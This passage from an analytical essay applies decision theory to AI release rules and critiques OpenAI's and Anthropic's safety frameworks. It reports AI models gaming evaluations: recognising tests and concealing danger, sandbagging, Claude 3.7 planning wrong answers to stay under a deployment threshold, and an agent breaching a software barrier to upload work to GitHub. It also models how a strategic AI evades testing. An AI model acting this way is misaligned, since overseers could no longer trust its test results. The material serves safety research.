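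Amber in this model means that the regulator should act on the score, which is already available, so it is not a good reason to wait. Whether a further test is worthwhile depends on its cost and on how often its result would change the action, and the basic model includes neither. Kaivanto notes that a regulator can add the value of expected scientific progress to the loss from a miss, but that requires a separate calculation like those above.

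### Can a sandbox hold a general-purpose model?

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, usually for about six months. Britain's medicines regulator, for example, runs one called AI Airlock for AI used as a medical device. In Kaivanto's model, limiting the scale and duration keeps the cost ratio in the amber range while the regulator learns. He concludes that general-purpose models are unsuited to sandboxes because he thinks nobody can identify the losses from a wrong decision about them.

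His argument is too strong if the aim is to limit harm during the trial. A regulator only needs to set a maximum for the harm a few users could do in a few months, not list everything that could follow a full release. If that maximum is 1 and the regulator expects the trial to reduce the average loss from its later decision by 3, the trial is worth running. But limiting the number of users doesn't usefully cap harms that one person could cause alone, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

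The argument is more convincing about what the regulator would learn. Sandboxes admit users who are unlikely to misuse the model, so seeing no misuse is weak evidence that the model is acceptable. If misuse would be found in 2% of trials with dangerous models and 1% with acceptable ones, a trial without misuse would have a likelihood ratio of 0.99, lowering the odds that the model is dangerous by only about 1%.

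The model's own behaviour is easier to study in a small trial, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. But limiting access to the model may not limit exposure when the model acts by itself. OpenAI reports that the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the software barrier meant to block outside access, then uploaded its work to GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

### Fixed waiting periods

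*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a minimum testing period before a developer's own staff can use a new model. The developer would file a fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing during the period, which would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency. Training could continue during the wait, because pausing it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

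METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that theft, misuse by staff, and misaligned behaviour during internal use can all happen before a public release. For similar reasons, *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against postponing public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use.

A waiting period based on expected losses would vary with the evidence. In the running example, the longest worthwhile wait is 4 days after a clean result and 75 after a mixed one, so a fixed wait of 14 days would be too long after the clean result and could be too short after the mixed one. A fixed period also doesn't specify which results should prevent use once it ends. However, an auditor can enforce it without trusting the developer's loss estimates, which a developer in a hurry could easily adjust. A fixed minimum wait that a decision rule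 can then extend would keep that advantage.

The minimum testing period should be long enough to run the tests. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods. That is about 28 calendar days, well above the proposed starting point of 10. annawang expects that the minimum will need to increase as models develop problems that appear only over long tasks or when many copies work together.

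Some waiting periods are meant to slow AI progress as well as allow testing. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed for the industry would delay it by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. These figures depend on a speculative forecast and don't measure what testers could find during the wait.

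Anthropic has also postponed early training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Reuters reports that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding back models had led to "costly delays".

### Releasing in stages

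Waiting is worth more when a release can't be undone. Kaivanto cites Arrow and Fisher's 1974 analysis of whether to develop a wilderness. A society that waits can still build later, but one that builds now can't restore the wilderness if it then learns that the wilderness was more valuable. Building now therefore also loses the value of the information the society could have used. Publishing an AI model's weights involves the same loss because it can't be undone either.

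A staged release lets a developer gather evidence before deciding whether to release a model to everyone. Suppose the developer in the running example offers a model on its own servers to 10% of users for one month, then to everyone for the remaining nine months unless it has seen signs of danger. If the model is acceptable, the developer loses 90% of one month's benefit, or 0.9. If the model is dangerous, the first month does harm of 1, and missing the danger adds a loss of 90. If the first month reveals 80% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms, the expected loss for a dangerous model is 1 + 0.2 × 90 = 19. Restricting the model for all ten months loses 2 if the model is acceptable and 20 if it is dangerous, so the staged release has a lower expected loss in both cases.

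If harm appears late, staging loses this advantage. For example, a criminal who needs a year to turn a model's advice into a weapon will leave no sign in the first month. If the first month reveals only 10% of dangerous models, the expected loss for a dangerous model rises to 82. At a prior risk of 5%, the staged release then has an average loss of 4.96, compared with 2.9 for restricting and 5 for deploying to everyone immediately. At that prior, staging has a lower average loss than restricting only if the first month reveals more than 56% of dangerous models.

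The first stage also has to be large enough to reveal rare harms. If a model does serious harm once in a million uses, the developer needs about three million uses for a 95% chance of seeing it. Ten thousand users who each send ten prompts a day would provide that many in a month, but a few dozen testers would not. The developer also has to keep the weights private during every stage that is meant to be reversible. Giving downloadable weights to 10% of users is effectively a full release, because any of them can pass the weights on.

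### Whether AI models check before they act

AI systems can also face the choice of whether to gather evidence before acting. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested four models with a benchmark called SAFE. Each model played a professional about to launch a system in one of five fields, such as healthcare or cybersecurity. The model could launch immediately or inspect safety evidence first. If it inspected, it saw a finding and chose to halt, proceed or partly mitigate the problem. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a halt earned nothing.

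The experiment varied the probability of a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), its severity, the penalty for inspecting (0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a possible cancellation of the project) and how the prompt presented the evidence. The experiment ran each model five times on each of the resulting 900 scenarios. The main results come from the version that offered a named safety report.

| Model | Inspected | Inspected when severity was negligible |
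|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% |

When severity was high, o3 inspected 89% of the time, and the other models almost always did. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% had much less effect, increasing the inspection rate by 13 to 21 percentage points for every model except Opus, which was already near 100%. Tafveez contrasts this with the models' explanations, nearly all of which described calculating expected value.

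The points in the experiment imply how large the effect of probability should have been. If any problem would cause a failure, inspecting gains 150 points times the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. A model that maximised its expected score would inspect at two of the four numerical costs when the probability was 10% and at all four when it was 70%, so its inspection rate would rise by 50 percentage points. If only problems of medium or high severity caused failures, the rise would be 25 percentage points. The models' overall response to probability was therefore too weak, but perhaps not by much. Tafveez's more direct test supports his interpretation. In cases where a model had skipped the inspection, raising the probability to 70% changed only 9% to 30% of decisions for three of the models, but 66% for Opus. Removing the cost of inspection changed at least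 91% for every model.

Models that inspected more often were not always more cautious afterwards. Opus halted after 53% of its inspections, compared with 71% for o3. When the finding warranted a halt, the models halted in 88% to 100% of cases. Partial mitigation was less reliable, since GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus did not specify the mitigation in most of their explanations for choosing it.

The scenarios were artificial, and each prompt told the model that it could inspect and what that would cost, so the results don't show whether a model would notice missing evidence unprompted. The effect of severity is harder to interpret than the effect of cost, because the severity levels differed in kind, with only the highest involving discrimination against a protected group. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspecting was free and created no further duties. When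 it cost 60 points, Opus inspected in 72% of cases and the others in 18% to 33%. A developer that lets an AI agent launch software should therefore make the important safety checks compulsory, or at least free, rather than rely on the agent to judge whether they are worth the cost.

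## Allowing for developers and models that respond to the rule

The calculations so far treat a test result as a random draw whose probabilities depend only on the state. That assumption suits Wald's batch of goods, which does not respond to inspection. But a developer has a financial interest in its model passing, and some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Models that behave well during tests

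Suppose that a share *s* of dangerous models recognise the test suite and behave well throughout, so they always get a clean result. The other dangerous models still get one 10% of the time. The probability of a clean result from a dangerous model is then:

*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*) = 0.10 + 0.90*s*

The developer in the running example should deploy only if the posterior odds of danger are below 0.025. At a prior risk of 5%, the prior odds are 1/19, so the condition is:

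(0.10 + 0.90*s*) / 0.80 × 1/19 < 0.025, or *s* < 0.31

If more than 31% of dangerous models conceal the danger, the developer should restrict the model even after a clean result. If all dangerous models conceal it, they always pass, while acceptable models pass only 80% of the time. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to 6.2%.

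The break-even share depends heavily on the prior risk.

| Prior risk | Share of concealing models above which a clean result no longer justifies deployment |
|---|---|
| 2% | 98% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 15% | 1.5% |

Concealment also makes an alarm weaker evidence, because fewer dangerous models raise one. The likelihood ratio of an alarm falls from 9 to 9(1 − *s*), so at a prior risk of 5% the developer should restrict instead of halting after an alarm once *s* exceeds 16%. If *s* is between 31% and 84%, restricting is best after every result, so the test suite has no value.

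A more careful dangerous model would copy the results of acceptable models, including their occasional mixed results and alarms. At a prior risk of 5%, the break-even share would then be 40%. If every dangerous model did this, no result would help distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones.

### What researchers have measured

To count towards *s*, a dangerous model has to recognise the test and then change its behaviour enough to hide the danger. Researchers know most about recognition. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.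 Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming that the models answered honestly.

Models mention being tested much less often than they can detect it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned it in under 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. The rate can be far higher in other settings. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that it rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are lower limits on how often models recognise tests, since a model may recognise one without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this as likely.

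Evidence is mixed on whether models change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak link in open models, although it examines behaviour in depth for just one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two studies. In one, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In the other, similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models.

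Models can also hide abilities by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted models to aim for a given accuracy. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more likely to underperform when told to. The experiment does not show that models would do this unprompted, but Taylor and colleagues point out that people could train a model to fail tests of dangerous abilities.

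*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which a model considered how to respond to a deployment rule. Claude 3.7 had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, and it planned some wrong answers to stay below the 50% threshold. It then reasoned that the test might really be of its ethics, and submitted correct answers.

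None of these studies measures *s*. A model that identifies tests well may never act on that ability, and most of the models studied are not dangerous in the sense that matters for release. A developer can still compare the break-even share for its prior risk with the share it finds plausible.

### Why more tests may not help

Kovařík and colleagues study a coding assistant that may be misaligned, meaning that it has the goal of inserting security flaws into the code it writes. The prior probability that it is misaligned is 50%. The company deploys the assistant for 10,000 tasks if it finds no flaws in 1,000 tests, and otherwise does not deploy it.

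If a misaligned assistant inserts a flaw in a fixed 1% of tasks, it passes a 1,000-task test with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. A clean record then lowers the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose that the assistant chooses its own rate of misbehaviour, *p*, but cannot tell tests from real tasks. If it values only the number of flaws it inserts after deployment, it will choose the *p* that maximises:

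(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

The first factor is the chance of passing, and the second is the average number of flaws it inserts after passing. Its best choice is *p* = 1/1,001, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and an average of about 10 flaws if it does. A clean record lowers the risk only from 50% to 27%.

If the number of tests doubled, the assistant would halve its rate of misbehaviour, so its chance of passing would stay at 37%. But the average number of flaws after deployment would fall to 5. Testing a strategic model more may therefore reduce the loss from wrongly deploying it without reducing the posterior risk.

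If the assistant can always recognise a test, it passes every time and can misbehave freely afterwards, so more tests achieve nothing. The same can happen if it only sometimes sees clear proof that a task is real, because if such proof is common enough in real use, the assistant does best by behaving well until it sees some. Kovařík and colleagues warn against relying on the exact results of such simple models, which mostly assume that the company notices every flaw.

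Combining different tests has a similar limit. Kaur notes that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it thinks it is being tested, extra sources of evidence cannot add more information than that strategy allows. If a tenth of dangerous models pass every test this way, the likelihood ratio of a clean record cannot fall below 0.1, even if acceptable models always pass. If more than 1% do, no number of prompts can produce the ratio of 0.01 that a regulator might require.

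### Developers that test until they pass

A developer can distort the results even if its model does not. Suppose it runs the suite up to three times, stops at the first clean result and reports only that run. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one clean result is:

- if the model is dangerous: 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271
- if the model is acceptable: 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

The reported result has a likelihood ratio of 0.27, not the 0.125 that a single run would give. At a prior risk of 10%, a regulator that believed there was only one run would calculate a posterior risk of 1.4% and allow deployment. The true figure is 2.9%, so the regulator should restrict the model.

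A missing report is also evidence. If a regulator knows that the developer would run the suite three times and report any clean result, the absence of a report has a likelihood ratio of 0.729/0.008, or about 91, which makes it much stronger evidence of danger than a single alarm.

A regulator that cannot prevent repeated testing could make each run harder to pass. Michaillat and McCloskey's *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* does this for scientific papers, where researchers may keep trying until a result is statistically significant. It raises the threshold so that false findings are as rare as intended even after researchers respond to the change. Keeping the overall miss rate at 10% over three independent runs would require a miss rate of about 3.5% per run.

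A developer may also run many different tests and publicise the favourable results. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus) finds that whether a regulator should correct for the number of tests depends on how total cost changes with that number. If the total cost is fixed, the regulator should apply a full correction, such as dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. If it rises in proportion to the number of tests, the regulator doesn't need to correct. An extra benchmark usually costs very little compared with training a model, so AI developers are closer to the first case.

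### Moving the threshold after the result

A developer might announce that it will deploy only after a clean result, then get a mixed result and decide that it is good enough. If it would always do this, its real rule is to deploy after anything except an alarm. That rule releases 55% of dangerous models, compared with 10% under the announced rule.

*On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mistake in a drug trial. A researcher gets a p-value of 0.01 and claims a 1% error rate. She would have claimed 5% if the p-value had been 0.05. If she would have counted any p-value up to 0.10 as significant, her true error rate is 10%.

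Their solution uses *e-values*. An e-value is a measure of evidence against a hypothesis that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, the inverse of the likelihood ratio is an e-value. In the running example it is 8 after a clean result, 1/3 after a mixed one and 1/9 after an alarm, and its average for a dangerous model is:

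0.10 × 8 + 0.45 × 1/3 + 0.45 × 1/9 = 1

Suppose a developer wants the expected loss for a dangerous model to be at most 12.5. After seeing the result, it can choose any release whose loss in the dangerous state is at most 12.5 times the e-value. The limit is 100 after a clean result, which is enough for full deployment, but only 4.2 after a mixed result and 1.4 after an alarm. Restricting has a loss of 20, so the developer must halt after a mixed result or an alarm. If it later found a restriction with a loss of 4, it could use that restriction after a mixed result without breaking the guarantee.

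The guarantee now covers the expected loss instead of the probability of an error. Chugg and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian methods also allow the losses to depend on the data, but don't give a guarantee that holds for every prior.

A developer can have good reason to change a threshold. If it learns that a restriction works less well than it thought, for example, it should recalculate. Changes to whole policies, such as those Anthropic and Meta made in 2026, can also be justified. A useful way to check a change is to ask whether the developer would have made it if the model had passed.

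### Setting the pass mark to deter bad applicants

A regulator can also use developers' incentives to its advantage. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) models drug approval as a game.

1. The regulator commits to a rule for approving drugs.
2. A company learns privately how good its drug is.
3. The company decides whether to pay for a trial.
4. If it does, the regulator applies the rule to the result.

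A company that expects to make money only if the regulator approves its drug will pay for a trial if:

probability of approval × profit from approval > cost of the trial

To deter companies whose drugs do not work, the regulator sets their chance of approval below the trial's cost divided by the profit. For an average late-stage drug trial, Tetenov divides a cost of $119.2 million by a profit of $802 million and gets 14.9%. For the best-selling tenth of drugs, whose sales are 5.5 times the average, the figure is 2.7%.

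*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the profit from approval affects whether companies test ineffective drugs. In its example, a trial costs $10 million, and 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones pass. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running a trial, so it does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company would gain $40 million on average from the same trial, so it applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

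The game also changes the minimax rule, which would otherwise reject every proposal. If the test deters every harmful proposal, the worst case is that nobody applies, and then the regulator loses nothing. Tetenov proves that when companies know how good their drugs are, the only admissible minimax rule is the most lenient test that deters every harmful proposal. A stricter test would reject more good proposals without deterring any more harmful ones. A regulator with a prior should be slightly more lenient, accepting a few mildly harmful proposals so that more good ones pass.

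A regulator could cap an applicant's earnings according to its evidence, instead of simply approving or rejecting it. Bates and colleagues prove that this deters every bad applicant exactly when the permitted earnings, divided by the cost of testing, are an e-value. If testing costs $10 million, the e-values in the running example would cap earnings at $80 million after a clean result, $3.3 million after a mixed one and $1.1 million after an alarm. On average, a developer with a dangerous model would only break even, while one with an acceptable model would make about $55 million.

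Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, extend this to applicants that pay once and keep testing until they choose to stop. They use a running e-value, which for a bad applicant has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching a level *a*, however long the testing continues. A regulator could therefore allow a limited release worth $50 million when the e-value reaches 10, and a wider one worth a further $500 million when it reaches 100. A bad applicant's expected earnings would be at most $50 million/10 + $500 million/100 = $10 million, no more than it paid to enter.

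### Where the approval game does not fit AI

The main problem is that safety tests are cheap compared with the profits from a successful model. If testing costs $1 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the test would have to pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous models to make applying with one unprofitable. Showing this with 95% confidence would require testing 2,995 dangerous reference models, all of which would have to fail. Training costs far more than testing, but the developer has already spent that money by the time it decides whether to apply.

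A deposit could make failure expensive. In the same example, suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of a clean result and the developer loses its deposit after any other result. A deposit of more than $110 million would make applying unprofitable for a developer that knew its model was dangerous. A developer with an acceptable model would lose the deposit 20% of the time. Its average loss would be $22 million per application, which is small compared with its expected gain of $800 million.

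This still assumes that the developer knows whether its model is dangerous, but it may be running the tests to find out. Tetenov shows that his result also holds for uncertain applicants if their beliefs are reasonable and some further conditions are met. A sincerely overconfident developer will apply anyway.

*Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) treats the decision to apply as evidence of the applicant's private beliefs. If testing cost half as much as approval was worth, a developer would apply only if it thought it had at least a 50% chance of a clean result, which in the running example means it puts the risk at 43% or less. If testing cost only 0.1% of what approval was worth, even a developer certain that its model was dangerous would apply, so the application would reveal nothing about its beliefs.

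The game also assumes that a company that does not apply gains nothing and that applicants cannot influence trial results. But an AI developer can use an unapproved model internally, and can train a model to do well on the test without making it any safer.

### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

Fees and deposits do not deter a misaligned model, and its test results may be worthless. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much influence to give an AI when nobody can find out whether it is aligned.

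In one example, a hospital knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment but not which ones. It can give an AI new information that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and ask how the groups relate to the need for treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. The AI's answer must be consistent with 40% of all patients needing treatment.

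In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4. A misaligned AI could instead claim that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim passes the hospital's check. The hospital then treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, for an average payoff of −0.6.

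The hospital can limit this harm by giving the AI information that separates only a small group from everyone else. Fudenberg and Liang plot each choice's worst-case payoff against its best-case payoff and discard the dominated ones, which leaves three main options.

| What the AI can distinguish | Worst case | Best case | Best if the weight on the worst case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups of 40% and 60% | −0.6 | 0.4 | below 1/3 |
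| A group of just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

The weight can represent the probability that the AI is misaligned. The middle option, which Fudenberg and Liang call a hedge, then resembles restricting a model. The hedge exists only when between a third and two thirds of patients need treatment. Outside that range, the hospital should switch directly from trusting the AI fully to not trusting it at all as the weight passes 1/2.

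The paper supports restricting models when tests cannot be trusted, because limiting an AI's influence works whether or not the AI is honest. Its thresholds should not be applied to model releases, because it assumes a wrong treatment does no more harm than a right one does good, while the running example has a loss ratio of 10. Capping the number of users also limits harm less reliably than capping the number of patients.

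### Making results harder to manipulate

One remedy is for the AI developer to register its rule before testing starts, listing the model version, the tests, the number of runs and the action for each result. Kaur notes that medicine adopted pre-registered trials after failures such as thalidomide, which regulators and doctors had accepted on weak evidence of safety. Registration would let anyone see if the developer moved a threshold or left out a run, but not whether it had tried the tests privately first. A published threshold also gives developers and models a target, as it did for Claude 3.7, so testers should publish the rule but keep the prompts secret.

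A full record of runs solves the problem of repeated testing. If the developer gets two mixed results and then a clean one, the combined likelihood ratio is 3 × 3 × 0.125 = 1.125, which is slight evidence of danger. The calculation is correct even if the developer stopped because the last run was clean, since the record includes everything that led it to stop. But if the developer changed the model between runs, the earlier results are for a different model, and the clean result may only show that the new version has learned the test. The final run should therefore use prompts that nobody used in training.

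Outside testers have less reason to hide bad results, though a developer that chooses and pays them may favour lenient ones. They also cannot stop a model from recognising a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to know it was being tested. A decision rule needs an action for when an evaluator declines. If dangerous and acceptable models are equally likely to cause this, the prior risk stays the same, and if that risk is 5%, the developer should restrict the model.

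The best protection is evidence that the tested party cannot shape. Testers with access to a model's internals can sometimes make it behave during a test as it would with real users. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) cites another method: making small random changes to a model's weights, which can improve its score if it has been underperforming. Kovařík and colleagues caution that advanced models might learn to mislead methods that examine their internals, although this may be harder than misleading ordinary tests. Records of real use are also hard to manipulate, but they become available only after some users have had access.

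These methods can be useful even if they are imperfect. At a prior risk of 5%, if the share of dangerous models that conceal fell from 40% to 20%, the posterior risk after a clean result would fall from 2.9% to 1.8%, and the developer could deploy.

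## Checking the rules that developers and regulators use

A rule that a developer registers before testing can still be too vague to apply. The earlier steps suggest six questions to ask about any written rule.

1. Does every possible result have an action, including an unclear result and a test that the evaluators decline to finish?
2. Does a worse result ever lead to a milder action, which would mean that another rule dominates this one?
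3. How often do the tests miss danger, and how often do they raise false alarms?
4. Which prior risk and losses does the rule assume, or which criterion replaces them?
5. How often can the developer repeat a test, and how does it combine the results?
6. Who decides, and who can overrule that person?

A rule for the running example could answer all six questions in a few lines. The developer deploys the model after a clean result, halts after an alarm, and restricts the model after a mixed result or if the evaluators decline to report. The rule assumes that the tests miss 10% of dangerous models and flag 20% of acceptable ones, that the prior risk is 5%, and that the losses are those in the example's table. The developer can repeat the tests once, with new prompts, and must multiply the likelihood ratios of both runs. The chief executive decides, and the board can only make the action stricter.

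Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. New laws increasingly rely on these frameworks to hold developers to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores them on 65 criteria. The six questions cover less, and mainly test whether an outsider with the test results could work out which action the rules require.

### OpenAI's framework

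OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of risk. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and recommends what to do.

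| Finding | Action | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores below the warning levels | The group may recommend no further action | How often a High model scores this low |
| Unclear evidence | A "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming | How many deep dives OpenAI can run, and how it combines them |
| High, with good enough safeguards | Deploy | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| High, with weak safeguards | Improve the safeguards or change the release conditions | When to give up and halt |
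| Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard | What that standard is |

The framework passes the monotonicity test because its actions become stricter as the findings get worse. It also assigns the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who can decide without the advisory group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members. The board can reverse the decision.

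The link between scores and findings is much looser. OpenAI sets warning levels in advance, but the group that makes the findings then relies on "holistic judgment", so two groups could reach different findings from the same scores.

OpenAI aims for tests with high precision and high recall but gives no figures for either. Recall is the share of dangerous models that the tests flag, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, and it depends on the prior risk. If a mixed result or an alarm counts as a flag, the recall of the tests in the running example is 90% at any prior risk. Their precision is 19% at a prior risk of 5% and 66% at 30%. A developer that publishes precision should therefore publish the prior risk too, or give the false-alarm rate instead.

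OpenAI's standard for safeguards is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI gives no level of assurance and so commits itself to little. In the running example, the missing number can determine whether the developer should restrict or halt. A mixed result raises a prior risk of 10% to a posterior risk of 25%. If the restriction leaves a fifth of the harm, halting is best only above a risk of 28.6%, so restricting is better. If it leaves half the harm, halting is best above 13.8%, so the developer should halt.

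Deep dives could also weaken the tests. If a deep dive that found no danger simply overrode the first test's warning, a greater number of dangerous models would pass, so OpenAI would have to count the original result as well.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the newer one depends on legal thresholds for computing power. A developer with two rules should specify which one applies when they lead to different actions, and the simplest option is to take the stricter action.

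### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's original policy had a clear rule for halting. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that rule. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table covers Anthropic's own plans.

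| Capability | Anthropic's plan | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve existing protections, such as filters and checks on trusted users | How often an attack on the filters can succeed |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to make new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Which result would prevent a release |
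| Sabotaging important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | How much evidence of sabotage is too much |
| Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Work on stronger security, log all important development work, assess alignment and obtain an outside review | Whether development continues if this work falls short |

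Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to meet that standard if others don't.

Anthropic makes the actual decision in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. This is closer to a comparison of expected losses than anything in OpenAI's framework, because it counts what the world would lose if Anthropic held a model back. But the policy doesn't specify the prior risk, losses or error rates, so almost any test result is compatible with any action. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that the policy depends on trust and describes a plan rather than commitments.

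Anthropic argues that AI changes too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It admits that a drawback of this approach is that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument. But if a report covers a model that passes the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information, the policy requires at least one independent reviewer to see the fuller version and publish comments.

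### When a developer cannot rule out danger

Some developers treat a model as having reached a threshold unless they can show that it hasn't. This makes "dangerous" the null hypothesis, so the rule limits misses, however many false alarms that causes.

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it can complete at least half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and the developer tests it on 20. A model that completes exactly half of such tasks would solve five or fewer of the 20 about 2% of the time, and six or fewer about 6% of the time. The developer can therefore rule out danger at the 5% level only if the model solves five or fewer. A model that can complete 40% of such tasks is acceptable, but the developer would treat it as dangerous 87% of the time because it would solve more than five.

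With 200 tasks, the developer could rule out danger after 87 or fewer successes, and would wrongly flag the same model only about 14% of the time. The clause therefore gives developers a reason to run better tests. The opposite clause, which treats a model as acceptable until the developer proves otherwise, rewards weak tests, because with 20 tasks it would clear 87% of models that can complete 60% of the tasks.

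Whether the clause makes sense depends on the action it triggers. In the running example, restricting is better than deploying once the posterior risk exceeds 2.4%, so failing to rule out danger is often reason enough to restrict. Halting requires a posterior risk of 28.6%, and a developer can be far from ruling out danger even when the risk is much lower.

Companies have mostly attached undemanding actions to the clause. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached an earlier version of the AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore committed to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's framework has no such general clause, though it does require a cautious upper estimate of a model's abilities if testers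 cannot overcome sandbagging. In practice, the company went further and began planning in December 2025 as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, in *OpenAI*).

OpenAI also uses the clause for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when software detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This rule has a clear result, a deadline and a default action. It also makes sense when the probability of a real breach is very low. If a needless pause has a loss of 1 and ignoring a real breach has a loss of 100, staff should pause whenever more than about one alert in a hundred is real.

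### When competitors go ahead

A rival's release justifies a more lenient rule only if it changes how the developer's own options compare with each other. The two companies' clauses differ on this point.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The overall-risk condition is close to the right test because it concerns the harm that OpenAI's own choice would add.

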